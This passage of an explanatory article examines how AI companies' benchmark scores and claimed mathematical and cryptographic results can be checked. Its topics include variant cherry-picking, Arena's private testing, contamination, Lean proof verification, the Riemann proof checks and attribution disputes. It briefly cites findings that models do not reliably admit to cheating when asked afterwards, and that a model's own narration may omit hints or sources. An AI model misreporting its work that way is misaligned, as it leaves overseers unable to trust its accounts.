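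The expected best score is about p + c√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true solve rate, n is the number of tasks, and c grows with the number of variants, from 1.54 for ten to 2.25 for 50. A single variant with a true rate of 60% would solve 35 or more of 50 tasks a little under 10% of the time, but at least one of ten such variants would do so about 63% of the time. These figures assume that each variant has an independent 60% chance of solving each task. If all ten reliably solve the same easy tasks, their scores will differ less and the best will be closer to 60%.

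To reveal the selection, the company would have to disclose how many variants it tested and what each one scored. Publishing the winner's transcripts would not reveal it, because all the winner's successes are real. The company could also run the winner again on new tasks, where its expected score would return to 60%. Choosing the best of several settings has a similar effect. OpenAI's announcement of Astra included the disclaimer that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", meaning it reported the best result from several levels of computing effort.

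Repeated tries can raise a score even more. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, its pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k tries) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A weak agent with a 30% chance of solving each task would therefore score about 76% with four tries (1 − 0.7^4), which beats the company's 70%. Readers can detect this only if the company publishes the number of attempts per task and the result of each one.

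Repeated attempts help real agents less than the formula predicts, because agents tend to fail the same tasks again. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7% over four attempts. The formula gives a 99.8% chance of at least one success, but Ansari and colleagues measured 91.4%. A reader who has only one of these scores can't reliably calculate the other.

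### Meta's 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site scores each model on its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten during the study period.

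Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each company can test at once, perhaps to three.

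Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants, capacity permitting. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This is true, as each margin was about 20 points, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can submit identical copies and publish only the higher score gains from chance alone.

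The size of the gain is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation, but their paper reports the result differently in two places, as about 100 points from ten variants and as about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated that a company testing 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

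Arena is probably right about the luck. Its users keep voting on the released model, so a score that was too high tends to fall, whereas a score on 50 fixed tasks stays wrong until somebody runs a new test. New votes would not correct for a company choosing the variant that Arena's users like best, which may not be the most capable one. Arena sees this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the cherry-picking. Arena later promised that, for models from companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

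Singh and colleagues did not have the final scores of Meta's variants, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Meta gained. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. According to Forlini, Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's benchmark scores by using an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

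Private variants also collect users' questions, which a company can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had received less than a third combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test has only 500 fixed questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different.

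### Keeping questions out of the training data

Public questions let outsiders find bad tasks and wrong answers, but they can end up in the next model's training data. Cutting off internet access during the test doesn't solve this problem. Astra still solved 46 of the physics problems without internet access, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorized large parts of the research literature.

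An evaluator can compromise between openness and secrecy in several ways.

| Choice | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Questions and answers stay out of public training data | Only insiders can find errors, and whoever runs the model on its own servers sees the questions |
| Part release | Outsiders can judge the style and difficulty from examples | The examples may be better than the rest |
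| Marker strings | Developers can filter out any file that contains a unique random string | It depends on their cooperation, and people copy questions without the string |
| Delayed release | The test stays clean while people are using the score | Outsiders can't check the claim until later |
| Fresh tasks | The model could not have trained on them | Each batch needs new experts and may differ in difficulty |

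*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness is compatible with keeping test questions out of training data. If the questions are public, honest developers can remove them from their training data, and outsiders can investigate developers they suspect of training on them. This works only if developers want to remove the questions, and the paper accepts private test sets, verified access and delayed release as safeguards.

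The company in the example could publish a few of its tasks now and the rest in a year. In the meantime, it could release a table that lists all 50 tasks by number, with the result of every attempt. Readers could use the table to check the total, calculate the range and see how much repeated attempts had helped, and it would not give later models any tasks to train on.

Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems and recommends reading the logs of models' attempts at them. *PHYRD* (2026), a theoretical physics test, relies on new tasks. Planned updates will add dated tasks from newly published research and keep a record of each version, so that people can trace an old score to the questions used.

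New evaluation tasks don't stay unseen for long. Chandra and colleagues have put their 50 problems online, and one solution has already appeared in the literature. They also can't be sure that the problems were uncontaminated at the start, because some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving them.

A benchmark can also do without a secret answer key. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there was no solution to leak when they set the test. The AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that allows a small program to check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) on a budget of $300 per problem. But this method suits only subjects where a machine can check whether an answer is correct, and a problem becomes useless for the test once somebody publishes a solution.

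### Who owns the test

A private test protects against contamination only if the companies being tested can't see it. When Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

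Epoch AI had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract would have let it tell them the sponsor was an AI company. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

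OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own results for the released model on April 18, 2025. Epoch AI measured about 10%, according to an article reprinted by BusinessGhana.

This gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. The article notes that Epoch AI used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used the earlier 180, and that OpenAI's December announcement included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's. The model was different too. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on visual puzzles, had measured 76% for the preview version of o3 with a limited computing budget and 88% with a much larger one. It stated that every released version was smaller than that preview. OpenAI's 25% may well have been accurate for the system it tested, but customers couldn't buy that system.

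Epoch AI compared the scores that companies reported on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own results and found that most matched closely. This suggests that companies rarely invent or inflate scores on that test. But a model that had trained on the questions would do well in both the company's evaluation and Epoch AI's, so the comparison can't rule out contamination.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. The most useful item-level release would mark the problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen, so that readers could compare its models' scores on those problems with their scores on the 50 whose solutions it was not given. A very large gap would be a warning sign. But if a model scored 80% on the first group and 70% on the second, the difference could be chance, since the margin of error on 50 problems is about 13 points. OpenAI also has the questions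 for all 50, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, which could narrow the gap.

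## Showing that a mathematical or cryptographic result is correct

Outsiders could not settle the argument over FrontierMath scores because they had neither the problems nor the answers. A proof or an attack that breaks a cipher is easier to judge, since the claimant can publish it in full and readers can check it without knowing who produced or funded it. Checking can take anywhere from a few seconds on a laptop to months of work by specialists.

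### A counterexample anyone can compute

According to the Jacobian conjecture, every polynomial map over the complex numbers whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

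In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had resolved the conjecture. The model's counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check it, a reader multiplies out the determinant, confirms that it is a nonzero constant, and then confirms that the map sends two given points to the same place, which means it can't have an inverse. Ordinary algebra software can do the whole calculation.

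The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. Checking a result can therefore be trivial even when discovering it was very hard. Few claims are this easy to check, because a general statement can be refuted by one example but not proved by any number of them.

### Attack code anyone can run

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a faster way to attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. A digital signature scheme lets someone sign a message with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. HAWK had by then survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.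 Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack if somebody could find it efficiently, and Claude found such a symmetry.

For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published demonstration code with its paper. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes on the blog Cryptography Engineering that the code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK meant for testing attacks.

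A skeptic can create a new pair of keys, give the program only the public one, and see whether it recovers a key that signs a message of the skeptic's choice. If it does, the skeptic knows the attack works on that version of HAWK without having to trust Anthropic. But the test doesn't cover the versions that HAWK's designers proposed for real use, because attacking those remains impractical. Anthropic's claim that the designers would have to double their key sizes rests on a mathematical analysis of how the work required for the attack grows, so someone has to read that analysis to check the claim.

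Anthropic's researchers have reason to trust an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, because it recovers randomly chosen keys when they run it on a desktop computer. But when they announced the result in July, they had not yet worked out exactly how much encrypted data the attack needs or why some keys are harder to recover than others.

### How Lean checks a proof

For most theorems there is no counterexample to compute and no program to run. The claimant can instead write a formal proof in Lean.

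Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, a label that programming languages use to track what a piece of code produces. A proof of the statement is a piece of code with that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

Lean's kernel is the small program that checks the types in a proof. It works out the type of each piece from the types of its parts, and rejects the proof if a function receives an input of the wrong type. It then compares the type of the whole proof with the statement of the theorem. If they match, Lean accepts the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

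People and AI models usually write this code using tactics, which are commands that fill in routine algebra or search for the next step, rather than piece by piece. Every tactic has to produce something the kernel can check. As Lean's manual points out, a bug in a tactic therefore doesn't threaten the system as a whole, and the same is true of a mistake by an AI model.

*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, argues that having one computer check another is not circular, because the two programs are very different. An AI model is statistical and can produce a plausible but wrong step, whereas the kernel applies fixed rules literally.

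### What a reader still has to confirm

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what the claimant says. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Someone could also redefine the whole numbers and then "prove" a sentence that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The best protection is to use a statement that other people wrote and reviewed before the proof existed. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains such statements for several famous problems. For anything else, a Lean expert has to read the statement.

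A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper and Lean code for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code and the paper don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two different proofs. If both are right, the theorem is still proved, but mathematicians can't rely on the code to check the paper's steps.

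The next check is that the proof adds no axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Three are standard and harmless. Any other axiom needs an explanation. If the list includes "sorryAx", the proof is incomplete, because that axiom comes from "sorry", a placeholder for a step to be filled in later.

Finally, the checker has to be sound. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof contained no placeholder, but it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to the account that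 skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Running a second checker helps, but that checker can have bugs of its own. The checker nanoda, written in a different programming language, did not share the kernel's bug. But according to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar built a proof that exploited that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time.

Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed a nonsensical proof beside the blue ticks that normally show that a theorem has passed Lean's checks. A fault in a function that cuts up text caused this.

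Lean's manual recommends more thorough checks for proofs from less trusted authors, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

| Check | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted this theorem | Gaps or extra axioms in earlier results that the theorem uses |
| List of axioms | Finds those gaps and axioms | Code that bypasses the kernel |
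| lean4checker | Runs the stored proof through the kernel again | Corrupt files that an attacker has prepared; tricks that change a statement's meaning |
| comparator | Builds the proof in isolation, checks an exported copy and compares its statement with a trusted one | Bugs in the kernel or in comparator; a mistake in the trusted statement |

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The zeta function takes complex numbers as input and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

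On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He released a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) counts around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code. Nobody could read all of it, so confidence in the proof depended on the machine checks.

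Alpöge's final theorem uses Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, excluding s = −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s = 1, where the function has no finite value. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody had to accept a definition that Alpöge or Claude had written.

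Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began publishing results the same day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) include the proof, logs, instructions for repeating the checks, and checksums, which let readers confirm that they have the same files. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped to check an Anthropic result. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude, but its involvement would be a serious weakness if readers had only Sutherland's word.

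All the files compiled without errors. The copies of Mathlib matched the official ones byte for byte, which ruled out a secretly altered definition of the zeta function. Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the fault that Trail of Bits had found, so successful compilation alone would not have shown that the proof was correct. The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.

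Volunteers also wrote a separate file that contained the statements without proofs and relied only on Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that these statements matched the ones Alpöge had proved.

The remaining checks ran on an exported copy of the proof, a data file of about 62 gigabytes. A malicious Lean project could take over the computer that builds it, but the export can't run any code. The checker nanoda accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads.

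Sutherland also listed the problems. The checker lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files, then passed them with a higher limit. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it didn't support one of the constructions in it. Neither checker rejected the proof, but either problem could have started a rumor if the logs had not been public.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They organized their statement around four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days before Alpöge's announcement: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. When they published it, dozens of people had already compiled the code and obtained the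 same export.

Their joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that this run was still unfinished on the morning of November 22. The discrepancy makes little difference because the official kernel had already accepted every file individually, and four independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

Even with several checkers, a user still relies on the soundness of Lean's logic and on the software that turns each checker's code into a working program, as ammkrn explains in a guide to external checkers. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, reduce the worry about Lean's logic because they come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false theorem. For a mistake to go undetected, the same false step would have to get past several programs that different people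 wrote in different languages. Maier quotes Sutherland's estimate that the chance of anything fishy is "approximately zero".

The exact statements also show the limits of the result. Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis as well. Mathematicians often use that name for a claim about many families of functions, but the Lean code proves it for only one, the Dirichlet L-functions.

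### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original code took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server. Volunteers who tried to shrink it found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the mathematical tools it needed. Automatically deleting unused parts removed only about 8% of the code, and the shortened version never compiled.

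On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two rewritten versions. One has about 300,000 lines and includes explanatory notes. The other has about 76,000 lines and can be built in one to two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 cores, 24 gigabytes of memory and a compiled copy of Mathlib. A rewrite of this size could easily have introduced mistakes, but people could run the checkers again instead of comparing it with the original line by line. Techno-Science (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors.

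Alpöge also said in his announcement that he had chosen not to publish a written version of the proof, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could check this claim, but news reports repeated the figure. Three days later he said he had been joking. The joke didn't affect the proof, because none of the checks relied on his description of it.

Even the short version doesn't explain the proof. In the days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein, with help from several AI models, has drafted a 265-page account of the mathematics, but some of its intermediate results still lack proofs that people can readily follow. Before awarding its $1 million prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

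### When experts have to read it

Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic published a result about AES, the most widely used block cipher. This result was much harder to check. The version of AES Claude studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers test its strength by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Claude improved the best attack of its type on the seven-round version.

These attacks compute a large table in advance, then look up fingerprints of encrypted data in it. At one stage, the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Claude found other ways to speed up the attack, and Anthropic puts the overall speedup at 200 to 800 times, depending on how one measures the running time.

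Nobody can confirm this by running the attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice and then takes 2^89 cipher operations. A computer that performed a trillion operations per second would need about 20 million years for the cipher operations alone. A checker can test the fingerprint on small samples, but has to read the argument and count the operations to establish how much work the full attack takes. Green notes that the speed-up is only theoretical and might disappear if somebody worked out all the details.

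| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the discovery | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Time Claude needed | 60 hours, including its own verification | About a week |
| Main evidence | Code that recovers keys in hours on a weakened version | A written argument about running time |
| Human checking | Run the code; read the analysis for full-size keys | Two researchers for nearly a month |

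The month spent on the AES result may make it seem harder to check than it is. Anthropic's researchers were not cryptographers, and their several hundred hours of work included learning the subject and preparing the paper. A specialist would probably have been faster, but specialists are scarce and have their own work.

Expert review can also take years and still end without a firm answer. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Xataka, in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% certain of it. Hales then started a project to produce a formal proof, which took from 2003 to 2014. Alpöge and Claude found and formalized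 their proof in about six weeks.

### Checking as the bottleneck

Green argues that verification now limits how fast AI can advance research. Models can produce real results, but in his experience they are even better at producing misleading results that look real, and people have to tell the two apart. The exceptions he sees are attacks that anyone can run, counterexamples that anyone can compute, and machine-checkable proofs of well-understood theorems. Anthropic's researchers similarly report that verification took up the vast majority of their time over several months.

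The Riemann proof, released four months after Green wrote, suggests that he was right about the exceptions and that they can be very large. Volunteers verified one of the most famous results in mathematics in about a day, mainly because the statement was already in Mathlib. No comparable library entry exists for a claim such as "this attack on AES is 200 times faster". Before that claim could be formally proved, an expert would have to define what counts as an operation and how much a lookup in an enormous table should count. In cryptography, formal proofs may shift much of the human work from reading arguments to reading definitions. Green thinks such proofs can help, but warns that they depend heavily on how the theorem is worded, which often takes a human expert to check.

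The main constraint on checking seems to be the number of people who can do it, rather than money. If the AES researchers spent 400 hours and their time cost $150 an hour, the checking cost $60,000, less than the computing bill for the discovery. A company that publishes hundreds of results at once can quickly use up the time of the few people qualified to check them. It can reduce their work by using an established formal statement, releasing an export that is ready to check, and shortening the proof before publication.

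None of these checks shows how a result was found. The Riemann code would pass every test even if Alpöge had written all of it himself. Readers depend on his note, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, to know how much Claude contributed. In the note, Alpöge writes that he chose the starting point and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The HAWK code would recover the same keys even if the attack had cost $10 million instead of $100,000, if a lattice expert had supplied the main idea, or if Claude had first failed on 50 other schemes.

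## Showing that the AI produced the result

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved before and made headway on another eleven. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, objected at once. Bloom lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had only found existing papers that he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

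Checking the mathematics would not have caught this error, because the solutions were real. Weil's word "found" was defensible, since GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, but readers took him to mean that it had worked out the proofs itself. A transcript would have cleared this up in minutes by showing the model returning references. It would also have supported the smaller, true claim that GPT-5 is good at finding papers when the literature is scattered and the terminology inconsistent.

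For a claim that an AI produced a result, the useful records are:

- the prompts, with their dates, since a prompt may contain anything from the bare problem to the main idea of the proof;
- the transcripts, including failed attempts at the same problem;
- the first version of the argument, and the changes people made to it;
- the prior work the model could draw on, whether from its training data, a web search or files that somebody gave it;
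- the computing power it used, including on attempts that failed;
- the denominator, with an account of who chose the problems and how.

### The unit distance disproof

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that have more such pairs than a square grid, by a factor that grows as a power of n. Mathematicians had long believed that the grid came close to the maximum. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge, in comments solicited by OpenAI, wrote that the result would merit a top journal and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close".

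OpenAI said the result came from a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or targeted at this problem. Readers had little evidence for this beyond the company's statement. OpenAI did not name the model, and critics complained that it had not disclosed the prompts, methods or computing power used.

*But Dumbo could already fly?*, a post on The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that OpenAI also needed a control, meaning evidence that earlier models fail on the same problem. Without one, the success might be due to trying many Erdős problems until one was solved, a problem that happened to suit AI, or better elicitation. The AI would still deserve credit for the theorem in any of these cases, but the result would be weaker evidence that the new model was much more capable than the old ones. The post adds that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already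 on sale, to reproduce the result.

That reproduction is less damaging than it sounds. By then everyone knew that the conjecture was false, and a mathematician who knows this can steer a model toward a disproof and recognize when it is getting close. The original model had no such help from the literature, because most people who had worked on the problem believed Erdős's conjecture and were trying to prove it. A fairer control would give the older model the original prompt and no internet access, but outsiders can't run it without the prompt.

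Some of the missing evidence did reach an outsider. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus published an email in which the computer scientist Cal Newport explained that mathematicians had picked the counterexample out of a long transcript and rewritten it as a shorter proof. Bloom had reviewed the model's full output and said the model kept pursuing paths a human might have dismissed as not worth the time. The public can't check his description against the transcript, but he is a better witness than most because he had been quick to correct OpenAI the previous autumn.

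### Ten results for $2,000

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten more results, which came from an internal version of its next model, Astra. They include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and the first proof that some groups are not "sofic". (A group is a set of objects with a rule for combining them, and a sofic one can be closely approximated by simpler groups.)

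The release was much fuller than the one in May. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists manuscripts, a Lean proof of each result, and the model's account of how it reached each solution. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) puts the paper at 249 pages. In a blog post of the same name as OpenAI's paper, Willison (2026) called this "a decent level of transparency" but wanted the prompts. He also noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. A few days earlier, Anthropic had released some of the prompts behind its cryptographic attacks, including the instruction "we want proper research to find genuinely hard findings". There, a person pushed for ambitious results without supplying any cryptography. Without OpenAI's prompts, readers of the ten proofs could not tell whether a person had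 supplied any of the mathematics.

The narration is a poor substitute for a transcript. The model wrote it from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it left out dead ends, hints from staff or a paper that supplied the main idea. UK AISI found that models do not reliably admit to cheating when asked afterwards, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more reliable about where their ideas came from.

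OpenAI was reasonably clear about who did what. Its system generated the mathematical arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs with some help from staff. The company takes responsibility for correctness. But only the finished manuscripts are public, so readers can't tell how far the first output was from a proof.

Willison understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, while SiliconANGLE (2026) gives roughly $2,000 for all ten. OpenAI's wording supports the second reading, because it gives $2,000 as the price of all the tokens needed to find the solutions, or about $200 per result. This price is notional, because OpenAI applied the public rates for GPT-5.6 Sol to a model that was not yet on sale. It covers only finding these ten solutions, not the writing, the Lean proofs, the staff or any problem the model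 failed to solve.

### Ten successes out of how many?

The ten theorems are true whether OpenAI tried ten problems or 1,000, but readers need to know how many it tried to estimate how likely the model is to solve the next one. The table assumes that all the problems were about equally hard and that every attempt, successful or not, cost $200.

| Problems tried | Share solved | Chance of at least one success on five similar problems | Computing cost per success |
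|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Close to 100% | $200 |
| 100 | 10% | 41% | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5% | $20,000 |

In the first case, a mathematician with five problems of this kind should expect to lose them all to the machine. In the last, the same mathematician will probably get nothing for the money. (In the middle case, Willison's $2,000 per result would be right after all, by accident.)

The real figures would be more complicated. A successful run can stop as soon as it finds a proof, but a failed one may continue until the budget runs out, so failures probably cost more. The problems surely also varied in difficulty. OpenAI calls the ten "a selection", so it may have left other successes unpublished. Readers don't know how many problems the model tried or how many it solved.

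Companies can publish success rates when they want to. Google DeepMind reported in the spring that its AlphaProof Nexus system had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. The 2.5% success rate makes the nine solutions sound less impressive, but readers learn far more from it than from the number of solutions alone.

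### Whose ideas were they?

Within days, mathematicians found older ideas in two of the most exciting proofs. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but the paper presented it as new. Miller accused OpenAI of research misconduct in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The main step in the proof about groups combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and later changed the wording.

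OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and was meeting the usual standards for human mathematicians. It promised small updates to the paper, in line with normal academic practice.

A missing citation is a fault, but it doesn't show that the AI contributed little. Human mathematicians also build new theorems from other people's ideas, and Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the proof about groups "creative and at the same time elementary". The omission did undermine OpenAI's description of the result, because the model made a smaller advance if the two main ingredients were already in print than if people had made no progress for a decade. The transcript could confirm that Astra looked up Miller's argument during the run, if it did. Determining whether it instead absorbed the argument in training or worked it out again would require a search of the training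 data, and even that might not be conclusive.

Mathematicians had anticipated this dispute. On June 2, a working group of 16 published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. In it, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) ask mathematicians to:

- include a section in each paper that discloses the tools and computing resources they used;
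- search actively for the sources behind an AI's ideas, and admit it in the paper if they can't give proper credit;
- give reviewers precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs;
- accept sole responsibility for the correctness of the results and the citations.

They ask companies that work with mathematicians to meet the same standards. They also object to announcing results in press releases without the information scientists need to evaluate them, and to using particular mathematical tasks to measure a commercial product's general reasoning.

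The declaration does not specify the form of the disclosure or mention prompts, transcripts or failed attempts, so an author might comply with a few lines that name the model and the amount of computing used. It is firmer about credit, which Alper and colleagues would give only to people. OpenAI disagrees, arguing that putting a human author's name on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced. The two positions are closer in practice, because a paper can name the people who answer for it and state that a model produced the argument, which is roughly what OpenAI did in August.

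### The Navier–Stokes agents

OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8. The question is whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines in unusual detail how staff and AI agents produced its result. On September 1, after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, two asking for a proof and two for a disproof. About 100 agents first solved an easier problem, the Euler equations, in which the fluid has no viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other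 Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's Codex tool to pass the best ideas from group to group. They also switched to a better version of the model partway through. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

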